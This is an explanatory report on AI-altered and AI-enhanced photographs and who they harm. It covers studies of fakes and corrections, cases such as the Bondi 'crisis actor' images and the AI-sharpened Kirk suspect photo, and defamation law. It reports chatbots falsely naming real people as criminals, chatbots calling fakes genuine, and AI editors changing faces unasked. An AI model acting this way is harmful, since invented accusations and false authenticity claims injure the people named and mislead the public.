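| What the fake changed | Agreement: fake compared with original | Agreement: explained fake compared with fake | Feelings: explained fake compared with fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved Joe Biden's hands to a reporter's breasts | +0.20 | −0.57* | −0.53* |
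| Put Jeffrey Epstein next to the actor Jim Varney | +0.44* | −0.58* | −0.40* |
| Gave the model Kendall Jenner a mask and a Black Lives Matter sign | +0.50* | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| Had the activist Emma González tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target | +0.62* | −0.44* | +0.01 |
| Put an Antifa logo on a man hitting a police officer | +0.19 | −0.25 | +0.13 |
| Put swastika-like patterns on Democratic lawmakers' clothes | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.27* |
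| Made Donald Trump's face look bloated | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Ruffin and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced agreement for three of the seven fakes. This count slightly understates how well explanations work, because four of the fakes hadn't measurably changed agreement, so there was little to undo. Of the three that had, the explanation reduced agreement for the fakes of Varney and González but had no clear effect for the one of Jenner. The three fakes that changed agreement showed less prominent people or, in González's case, supported a claim about gun-control campaigners in general. Most viewers had presumably already made up their minds about Biden and Trump.

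The drop in feelings towards Biden, Varney and the lawmakers is harder to explain. People who read that a picture of Biden groping a reporter was fake agreed less that he touches women inappropriately, yet they felt worse about him than people who had seen the fake without a note. The note may have drawn attention to something quick viewers had missed, or the unpleasant image may have affected feelings regardless of the text. The drop could also be partly due to chance, because the survey included 28 comparisons of this kind, and one or two would be expected to look significant even if nothing had any effect.

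Ruffin and colleagues suggest that corrections should show the original photograph and leave out the fake. That seems sensible, but they didn't test it. The people who saw the originals in their survey had never seen the fakes, unlike most people who need a correction. The explanations also appeared with the fakes, so the survey doesn't measure the effect of a fact-check that arrives two days later.

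A correction may be less effective if the viewer has started to remember the event as the picture showed it. Pataranutaporn says in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, "People don't usually question their own memory". A viewer who is told that the picture was fake has no obvious reason to doubt a memory that seems to come from somewhere else.

### Labels and warnings

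AI labels have the advantage of appearing with the picture. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that a label alone isn't enough, because their edits produced false memories even though every picture in the second set was labelled. But the study had no group without labels, so false memories might have been more common without them. The label was also a poor warning, because "AI-enhanced" suggests better colours and the label appeared on unaltered pictures too.

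Clark and Lewandowsky tested clearer warnings in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). They showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and told some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but some people who believed them still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty. A confession is speech, so the result may not apply to a still picture of an act. If it does, a label saying that AI made the picture of Ben pushing Ana would protect Ben only partly, even among viewers who believed the label.

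### Who has tested a role swap?

None of these experiments altered a picture to swap the person acting with the person acted on. The razor study comes closest to moving an act from one person to another, but it did so in speech. The doctored video in the gambling study added an act that nobody had performed, so the study is the best evidence on false accusations but does not test reversals. The fakes of Biden and González also changed what one person was doing. The Antifa logo made a real assault look like the work of a different group, but the survey asked whether Antifa protesters are violent in general, and viewers could not identify the attacker.

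The claim that viewers would believe a photograph edited to reverse who shoved whom rests on inference. People quickly judge who is doing what to whom, altered pictures can distort their memories, and some witnesses will sign a false accusation after seeing doctored footage. A convincing reversal would probably fool some people, but these experiments don't show how many.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these questions, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people a photograph of one person pushing another, later show half of them a version with the roles reversed, and then ask everyone who pushed whom. Some of those who saw the reversed version could get a general AI label, and others a correction naming the person who really did the pushing.

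## What harms follow, and who bears them?

Altered pictures have exposed uninvolved people to harassment, made a shooting victim look like a fraud, humiliated a woman after her arrest and confused the public about what a murder suspect looked like. They may also distort trials and make people doubt genuine photographs, but the evidence for that is weaker. The person harmed most is usually the one in the picture or a stranger who looks like them or has the same name.

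| Harm | Who bears it | Main example | Origin of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blame and harassment | Strangers with a similar face or name | The two Steve Groves | AI enhancement |
| A victim recast as a deceiver | The victim | Arsen Ostrovsky | Deliberate fake |
| Humiliation | The person shown | Nekima Levy Armstrong | Deliberate edit |
| A misdirected investigation | Investigators, lookalikes and the suspect | The Charlie Kirk case | AI enhancement |
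| A distorted trial | Defendants and victims | *Washington v. Puloka* | AI enhancement |
| Doubt about genuine pictures | Anyone relying on a real recording | *Lee v. City of Troy* | No altered picture needed |

None of these cases began with an editor accidentally swapping two people's roles, so it matters how much of the harm in each case such an accident could have caused.

### False blame and harassment

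When viewers put a name to an invented face, they can blame an innocent person. Strangers can look up the name and send abuse within minutes, while a fact-check takes hours or days. Some targets are much better placed to reply than others. Of the two Steve Groves whom users wrongly named as the agent who shot Renee Good, one ran a newspaper that could publish a denial, while the other had only his gun shop's page and the local press.

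Other mistakes after the same shooting show a similar difference. *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press article (Goldin, 2026), describes posts that presented photographs of Renee Paquette, a former WWE wrestler, and her daughter as pictures of Good. Paquette commented under one of the posts, "Wrong Renée. My condolences to her family," though her fans would have recognised her without the correction.

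Users also mistook Gabriela Szczepankiewicz for Good. Both women's photographs had appeared in a 2020 Facebook post about a university poetry prize, which Good won and Szczepankiewicz received an honourable mention for. Goldin traced the mistake to that post but quotes no reply from Szczepankiewicz. Most viewers had never seen either woman, so they had no reason to notice the error.

Those photographs were genuine but wrongly captioned, and they led people to mistake the women for the victim, not the killer. A man with a Nazi tattoo on his neck faced a more serious false claim. Users took his image from a video posted two days before the shooting and said he was the agent. Goldin ruled him out because the agent had no tattoo there and his earlobe was a different shape.

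There is strong evidence that pictures can get the wrong person blamed, because journalists have identified several people who were wrongly blamed and explained the mistakes. It is less clear how much abuse followed, because nobody seems to have counted the messages that either of the two men named Steve Grove received. Private people are probably also missing from the record, since reporters are more likely to hear from public figures, such as a wrestler or someone who runs a newspaper.

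### The survivor and the fake blood

A fake photograph can make an injured person look like a liar by giving an innocent explanation for the injury. Genuine photographs of the person bleeding then seem staged.

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer who had moved to Australia a couple of weeks earlier, according to Gizmodo. He shared a selfie showing his head and arm covered in blood, and gave a television interview on the beach wearing a bandage. 1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025) reports that he still had bullet fragments in his head when he first saw pictures used to accuse him of faking the injury.

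The best-known picture shows a smiling man who looks like Ostrovsky sitting on the floor while a woman applies fake blood to his face, with make-up brushes and bottles of the "blood" on a table nearby. It had more than 41,000 likes on X when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined it. Many posts presented it as proof that Ostrovsky was a "crisis actor", someone paid to pretend to be a victim, or that the whole attack was staged.

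Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025) reports that the picture carried Google's invisible watermark. The lettering on the man's T-shirt was gibberish, one ear was malformed, and the bloodstains didn't match those in the genuine footage. In an uncropped version, the film crew had too few fingers. The clothes closely resembled Ostrovsky's, so whoever made the picture had probably given the software real images of him.

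Viewers who tried to check the picture could easily get the wrong answer. Grok's replies to users called it "consistent with a real photo", and a detection website put the probability that AI had made it at 0%. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT and Claude also classified it as real.

Ostrovsky was able to answer publicly. On 16 December he wrote on X that he had seen the images while being prepared for surgery, and called them a "sick campaign of lies and hate". The accusations continued. AAP's *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images* describes another picture, made from a photograph that the Israeli embassy had posted the same day. The original shows Ostrovsky in a hospital bed with his head bandaged. An Instagram user shared the edited version, which has no bandage, as proof that the "crisis actor" had healed in a day.

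In June 2026 an Australian Royal Commission (2026) listed online abuse and antisemitic hate messages sent to Ostrovsky among its exhibits. The exhibit is good evidence that he received abuse, but some of the abuse may have been unrelated to the pictures.

The make-up scene was deliberate, since a request to brighten or sharpen a photograph of Ostrovsky would not add a make-up artist and a table of fake blood. The missing bandage was probably deliberate too, but an accidental edit could produce the same result. AI tools have removed a tattoo from an immigration officer's arm and smoothed away a woman's skin condition, apparently without anyone asking. If a bandage disappeared in the same way, the person who requested the edit might not notice, and someone else could use the image to make the accusation.

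### An arrest with added tears

An edited photograph can humiliate someone by showing them losing their composure when they didn't, even if it doesn't accuse them of anything. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong did this on 22 January 2026, after federal agents arrested her over a protest at a church in St Paul.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted the original photograph at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, according to a column in the Santa Barbara Independent. The photograph shows Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression as an officer leads her away. At 10:54 the White House posted an altered version in which tears run down her face and, according to the column, her skin is darker. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that the White House caption called her a "far-left agitator" and that Vice President JD Vance reposted the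 altered picture.

When CBS News asked whether someone had altered the photograph, the White House press office sent a link to a post by its spokesman Kaelan Dorr, who had written, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." San Mateo Daily Journal's *FACT FOCUS* quotes the beginning of the post, which Dorr addressed to people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes". No court had convicted Levy Armstrong of anything. Dorr neither denied the alteration nor apologised for it. The picture looked like an ordinary news photograph and the caption announced a real arrest, although calling it a meme suggests that nobody should have taken it literally.

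Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present at the arrest, said she had been calm. He told CBS News that the picture was "a huge insult" and would prejudice potential jurors. Lawyers not involved in the case were less sure about the jurors, so the effect on her case, unlike the insult, is speculative. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), Jeffrey Lichtman said that some people might interpret the tears as guilt, but that he would use the picture to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby expected no judge to dismiss the charges or impose a serious penalty because of it.

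Levy Armstrong was able to respond publicly, and released her own video of the arrest the next day (Associated Press, 2026). Her husband had filmed the arrest, her attorney was speaking to national news outlets, and she is herself a civil rights lawyer and a former president of the Minneapolis NAACP. Few people under arrest have any of these advantages.

The White House defended the picture as a meme, which leaves little doubt that the change was deliberate. It is less clear which software was used. The Intercept first got a positive result from Google's watermark checker, but a later test classified the image as authentic. Hany Farid told CBS News that AI was probably involved.

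An AI editor could change someone's expression by accident. One of the AI-generated faces of the agent who shot Good was smiling, although a mask had hidden his mouth. An editor that redraws a small, blurred face could also turn a neutral mouth into a grimace. Streaming tears are much less likely unless somebody asks for them. An accident also wouldn't come with a hostile caption from a government account, and a user who made an honest mistake would have no reason to defend it.

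### A clearer picture of the wrong face

When the police are looking for someone, an AI-sharpened photograph can lead the public to search for the wrong person. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI published two photographs of a "person of interest" and asked the public to help identify him. Some people thought the photographs were too blurry and used AI to sharpen them.

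The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted an AI-edited photo of the suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting on Facebook, calling it a "much clearer image of the suspect". FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports that Facebook users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The software had distorted the flag on the man's shirt and added a watch to his left wrist. According to PolitiFact, the picture had a visible Grok watermark, and Grok had produced a different person. When someone asked Grok to improve one of the images, it made the man look like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president.

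The sheriff's office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but it kept the post up. When a Facebook user objected, the office replied that government agencies were strongly discouraged from deleting posts. That is a reasonable rule for preserving records, but the office could have kept a copy without still showing the public a false face.

Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 News that such pictures hamper investigations. He expected them to produce false tips and thought that someone who recognised the real suspect might not call the police if the suspect didn't match the more widely shared picture. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been documented in this case, and they had little time to develop because the suspect was in custody by 12 September.

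The evidence of confusion is stronger for the period after the arrest. The German broadcaster DW, in *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025), found social media users comparing the AI-generated face with the suspect's police photograph. They concluded that the FBI had arrested the wrong man because the ears, mouth and facial structure were different, but the software had introduced those differences. People had tried to make the suspect easier to recognise, and the AI image led some viewers to reject a genuine photograph of him.

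### AI-enhanced video in court

In a trial, an invented detail could help convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. The leading US ruling is *Washington v. Puloka*, a trial court's March 2024 decision in a triple-murder case where the defence wanted to use AI.

A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The footage was blurry, so the defence hired a videographer to improve it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. Resch describes the hearing in *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The videographer had no forensic training and admitted that he didn't know what footage the developers had trained the program on or whether it used generative AI.

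The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, testified that the program had increased the number of pixels about 16-fold. At most one pixel in 16 could therefore have come straight from the camera. Ordinary resizing also adds pixels, so the increase alone is not a strong objection. But resizing calculates the new pixels from the surrounding ones with a known formula, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. Fredericks's stronger objection was that the program had added information that wasn't in the original and removed some that was.

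The judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it, and the judge decided that this community was forensic video analysts, not film-makers. The judge also warned of a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that both sides were to use the original footage instead. The jury convicted the defendant that May, and the court sentenced him to life without parole.

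The court in *Puloka* prevented a possible harm, so the case doesn't show how an AI-enhanced video would have affected the verdict. One trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other courts, although Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved generative AI enhancement as trial evidence.

A convincing fake can harm a defendant before any trial begins. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a grand jury indicted someone based on an informant's recordings of something that never happened. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established how the informant made the recordings, so AI may not have been involved.

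### The unfinished rules on AI evidence

The committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts has worked on two proposals since *Puloka*. One, Rule 707, would apply when a party openly presents AI output without an expert witness. The party would have to show that the output met the standards for expert testimony, such as the reliable use of reliable methods. An enhanced video could fall under this rule if no expert witness explained it.

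The other proposal, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected fakes. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a two-step test. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. That is a much higher standard than the current one, which usually requires only enough evidence to let a jury find that the item is authentic.

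Neither rule is in force. In June 2026 the federal judiciary's main rules committee sent Rule 707 back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Furman's committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve, partly because so few courts have dealt with deepfakes. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey had seen anyone challenge audiovisual evidence as a deepfake, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. That suggests such disputes are rare, but a judge wouldn't know about a fake that nobody challenged.

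OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could make it harder for US courts to tell whether recordings are genuine (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). Even so, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rulemaking project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Ontario seems more likely to act soon. Its Civil Rules Committee was due in November to release the text of rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, 2026).

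The reasoning behind the federal draft is weak on photo enhancement. A background memo from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains why Rule 901(c) mentions only generative AI by quoting Professor Rebecca Delfino, who argues that AI photo enhancement doesn't pose the same risk and that a sharpened security video "could be wrongly challenged as synthetic evidence". But many sharpening tools are themselves generative, and one of them generated a new face for the Kirk suspect. The draft's definition of generative AI is probably broad enough to cover these tools, since it includes systems that create "derived synthetic content" such as images. A judge who followed Delfino's reasoning might still admit an enhanced picture.

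### The liar's dividend

Altered pictures also help people who want to dismiss genuine ones. If people know that AI can make convincing fakes, someone caught on camera can claim that the picture is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. If a real photograph shows Ben pushing Ana, Ben can say that an AI editor swapped their roles and cite research showing that editors do this. This harms Ana, especially if the photograph is her only proof.

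In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some also saw the politician's false denial. The denials increased support for the politician when participants read about the scandal, but mostly failed to do so when they saw it on video. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

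That is reassuring for anyone with a video, but the experiments predate today's best video generators, and people may now find the excuse more believable. It is also unclear whether a still photograph would hold up as well as video or be as easy to dismiss as text. The participants were judging politicians and might treat a dispute between two strangers differently.

In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance tells judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without considering it.

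The excuse may already have worked in court, at least for a while. Furman cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, a 2021 New York case in which the defence argued without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, and the court then reversed the judgment because of what the defence lawyer had said. The defendant might have won anyway, but the plaintiff had to go back to court to undo the result.

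## What can the person shown do in law?

Someone wrongly shown as an attacker can ask for the picture to be taken down and may be able to sue for defamation. Defamation is hard to prove when the error was accidental, especially in the United States. The person who posted the picture may not have been careless, US law protects most people who merely shared it, and the company behind the editing tool had no warning of the mistake. The newest laws on AI images mostly deal with nudity or labelling. No court seems to have ruled on an accidental image edit, so the closest precedents concern false text from chatbots and AI search summaries.

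Suppose Ana pushes Ben in a car park while Dan, a bystander in a jacket with his employer's name on it, stands beside her. A witness sends a dark photograph of the push to Clara, who wasn't there. Clara asks an AI editor to brighten it, and the edited picture shows Dan pushing Ben while Ana looks on. Clara doesn't notice the change and posts the picture with the caption "Fight outside the supermarket today". Hundreds of people share it, one of them adds Dan's name, and his employer suspends him.

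### What Dan has to prove

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling on false statements by Google's AI, lists five elements of defamation. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff and reach a third party. The third party must understand that it is defamatory, and there must be an injury.

The US Constitution also requires proof of fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person like Dan usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

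A realistic picture of a man shoving someone amounts to an accusation of assault, so the first element is easy to prove. Identification is harder to prove because, although a picture can refer to Dan without naming him, only people who recognised his face or jacket could have connected it with him until somebody added his name. He would need some of those people as witnesses.

Dan's case would be harder still if the editor had invented a face that merely looked like his. Steven Grove, the gun-shop owner in Missouri, resembled the AI-generated face of the agent who shot Renee Good, but that picture was made from a video of someone else. Grove would have a better claim against anyone who wrote that he was the agent than against whoever made the picture.

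Dan's suspension is good evidence of injury if his employer gives the picture as the reason. This matters because US courts generally don't award presumed or punitive damages to private plaintiffs who prove only negligence when the subject is of public concern. Dan could recover for lost wages, damage to his reputation and distress, but he would have to show that they happened.

### Was Clara careless?

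Dan's lawyer would point out that Clara still had the original on her phone and could have compared the two pictures in a few seconds. Clara would reply that she had asked only for more light, and that nobody expects brightening to change who is pushing whom. Her caption also blamed nobody. If she ran a news site, a court might expect her to know that AI editors redraw people and to check the edited picture. But she is a private user, and there is no settled practice among private users to compare her with, so Dan could easily lose on this point.

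Dan should send her the original as soon as he can get it. If she posts the altered picture again after that, she can no longer say she didn't know it was altered. Leaving the old post up is less clear-cut, because US courts usually look at what people knew when they published.

Many US states also allow a privacy claim called false light against someone who widely publicises a highly offensive false portrayal of a person. The portrayal doesn't have to damage the person's reputation. That could matter for a picture like the one of Nekima Levy Armstrong with added tears, which humiliated her without accusing her of anything new. However, the usual version of the claim requires that the publisher knew the portrayal was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, so it suits a deliberate edit much better than Clara's mistake. Some states reject the claim, and Minnesota's Supreme Court declined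 to recognise it in 1998.

Dan's position would be better in England, where a defamation claimant doesn't normally have to prove fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had made up a disreputable character called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued because readers took the story to be about him, and the House of Lords upheld his damages.

English law gives Clara some protection. Since 2013 a claimant has had to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), a lawyer who compares English law with a US chatbot case, writes that serious harm may be difficult to show if only one person saw an AI statement and didn't believe it. Dan has a much stronger case because the post got him suspended. Clara could also make a formal offer of amends, with a correction, an apology and compensation. If Dan refused it, she could generally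 use the offer as a defence, provided she had no reason to know that the picture was false.

### The people who shared it

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects the platform that hosts Clara's post and probably everyone who only pressed "share". In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to an individual who had reposted another person's article.

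The person who added Dan's name wrote those words, so Section 230 doesn't protect that person. They may be the best person for Dan to sue, because they made the identification explicit and had more reason to be careful before naming a stranger as an attacker. They could still argue that they relied on what looked like an ordinary photograph.

Clara could also argue under Section 230 that the false part of the picture came from the toolmaker. But a court would probably not accept this argument, because she requested the edit and chose to post the result.

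### When chatbots reverse people's roles

Suing the toolmaker raises different problems. In the closest precedents, a text model linked a real person to a crime someone else had committed. This is the same kind of error as attributing Ana's push to Dan, although those cases didn't involve recognising a face.

Brian Hood, a local politician in Australia, had helped expose an international bribery scandal, but ChatGPT described him as one of the offenders and wrote that he had gone to prison. In April 2023 he announced plans to sue its maker, OpenAI, in what many people hoped would be a test case. No court considered his claim. The Courier reports that he gave up mainly because the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

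Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the replies described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these descriptions fitted defendants whose trials he had covered. Copilot had connected the name on his articles with the crimes reported in them. Microsoft removed the answers, but reportedly only temporarily, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 770*.

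A similar case, James Keene's, has reached a court. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* is about his attempt to get a suspected serial killer to confess. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The summaries seem to have attributed the other man's crimes to him.

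### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

The maker of the AI tool won the first major US ruling on such a claim. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The reply contained the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025.

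The judge gave three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the reply as fact, because Riehl had seen warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things. Walters hadn't shown negligence or actual malice. He had also admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

Dan's case differs on the first and third points. Clara may have seen a warning in the editing tool, but the people who saw her post didn't, and Dan's employer believed the picture. Walters objected to relying on disclaimers even when the reader had seen them. His brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by saying it might not be true. The comparison is fair, and it fits even better when people pass on a picture without the warning.

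The second reason is a bigger problem for Dan. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes the judge's finding that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts will judge it by.

Dan might use benchmarks to fill that gap. If they showed that one company's editing tool swapped roles far more often than its competitors' tools, he could argue that the company had released it without reasonable care. But the company would say that OTS-Bench's results don't show how often brightening a photograph goes wrong. A test of that task would be much better evidence.

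### The cases against Google

In 2026 several claimants got further against Google. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 false AI-generated statements, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women and had a criminal record. In July Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case.

The ruling is a limited victory, because at this stage a Delaware court assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Google also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't decide that question. She didn't consider Section 230 either, because Google didn't argue it.

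The ruling still helps people in Dan's position. Adams held that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement. She also refused to reject the claim on the basis of disclaimers, because nothing before the court showed which warnings Google had given to which users.

Starbuck's best evidence of fault may be the letters that Google's legal department received from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements on 14 August. The court didn't have the letters, so it is unclear which falsehoods they mentioned. He also relies on an alleged reply from Google's AI stating that the company had deliberately biased it against him. Adams let that allegation stand for now. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, doesn't regard such replies as admissions or even evidence. That seems right, since a chatbot that invents crimes can also make up facts about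 its own design.

In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's claim proceed too, and treated whether there was a disclaimer as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny, a small site that covers AI lawsuits. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. In his amended complaint of 14 October, Keene says that he first complained to Google in May 2025, that the company apologised privately, and that false statements continued until late September 2026.

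Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, resembles Dan more closely because it appears to be a private plaintiff with measurable losses. The company says that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had shown. The blog describes the case as much stronger than earlier ones for these reasons.

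In January a federal judge sent the Wolf River case back to state court because Google had tried to move it too late. A March 2025 letter putting Wolf River's losses at $24.7 million had started a 30-day deadline, and Google didn't act until June. The judge didn't decide whether the summaries were defamatory, and no later decision seems to have settled that.

A court in Munich has gone further than any of the US courts. On 28 May 2026 it held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to fraud, and ordered it to stop. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that each violation could cost up to €250,000. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for DW that the judges rejected this argument because the summary was a self-contained statement and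 gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

The Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so the case is a useful model for accidental misattributions. However, the ruling isn't final, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

### A mistake that happens only once

Starbuck, Keene and the Munich publishers all say that they warned Google and that more false statements followed. A chatbot can repeat a falsehood whenever someone asks about the same person, so a complaint gives the company something specific to fix. Clara's edit happened once, and the picture is already on her account by the time Dan finds out. His letter could alert the toolmaker to a general fault, but it can't show that the company knew about this picture before Clara posted it.

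It is also unclear whether the toolmaker published anything, because it sent the picture only to Clara, who didn't know Dan and hadn't noticed the change. In the Walters case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a private drafting tool whose users own the output and are responsible for what they do with it. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* covers this argument. It is less convincing for an image editor, which returns a photograph ready to post rather than a draft the user may rewrite before publishing. US law can also hold the original publisher responsible for repetition it should have expected.

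Dan could try a claim for negligence or defective design instead. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who says that a ChatGPT user produced clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. She says OpenAI chose not to intervene, even though she gave it the user's name and asked it to. Dan gave no such warning, so he would have to base his claim on the software's design. He could argue that brightening a photograph doesn't require redrawing everyone in it. That is a good practical point, but courts have traditionally applied product-liability law to physical injuries, and it may not cover damage to reputation.

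### Should an honest mistake cost anything?

There are good reasons for making Dan prove fault. If every honest error could lead to damages, people might be afraid to post pictures of street violence or police shootings. In Minneapolis, bystanders' videos contradicted the government's account of Alex Pretti's death. Unlike a professional journalist, Clara has no lawyers or picture desk, and the threat of a lawsuit could stop someone like her from posting a genuine photograph.

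Toolmakers have a similar argument. Walters said it was negligent to release ChatGPT when OpenAI knew that it made things up. The Georgia judge replied that, under such a rule, even a careful developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that the ruling encourages companies to reduce errors because it protects those that take reasonable care. It also thinks a claim is more likely to succeed against someone who republishes a falsehood than against the toolmaker.

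Claims against republishers may fail because Clara and the people who shared her post may all have acted reasonably. Dan would then bear the whole loss, although only the toolmaker could have tested the software beforehand. An order to remove or correct the picture would be a sensible compromise. It would burden Clara very little, and nobody has much interest in keeping a false picture of Dan online. But US courts are reluctant to order removal before ruling that something is defamatory, and by then most people who were going to see the picture would have seen it.

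### The European duty of accuracy

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Dan can ask for a correction without proving that anyone was at fault. A photograph in which people can recognise him is personal data, and Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. Those responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay.

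The privacy group noyb used this duty against OpenAI on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that the reply falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), sent to the Norwegian data-protection authority that March, argues that the output breached Article 5(1)(d).

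noyb takes the opposite view of disclaimers from the Georgia court. Its lawyer Joakim Söderberg, quoted in Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, said that a company can't spread false information and then add a note that it may be untrue. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made it more accurate. noyb acknowledges that the false story stopped appearing after an update, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The complaint is only one side's interpretation of the law, but the text of Article 5 does support it, since it makes no exception for data that comes with a warning.

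If Dan lived in the EU, he could use the GDPR to ask Clara and the platform to erase the picture. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, but the EU's Court of Justice decided in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data to everyone on the internet. If they refused, he could complain to a regulator for free, which would avoid the expense that stopped Hood.

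The duty fits the toolmaker less well. Its software doesn't store a claim that Dan attacked Ben, and it may not have kept the picture. Many edits are meant to be unrealistic, so inaccuracy isn't always a fault. Dan's best reply is that Clara wanted a brighter version of a real photograph, and a picture that changes the attacker is inaccurate for that purpose.

### Laws written for AI images

Recent laws on AI images offer Dan less than their publicity might suggest.

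| Law | What it covers | Does it help Dan? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | No |
| Minnesota's nudification ban (2026) | AI tools that "undress" people | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Marking AI output and disclosing deepfakes | Slightly |
| Proposed likeness protection (Denmark) | Realistic digital imitations shared without consent | Probably, if enacted as proposed |

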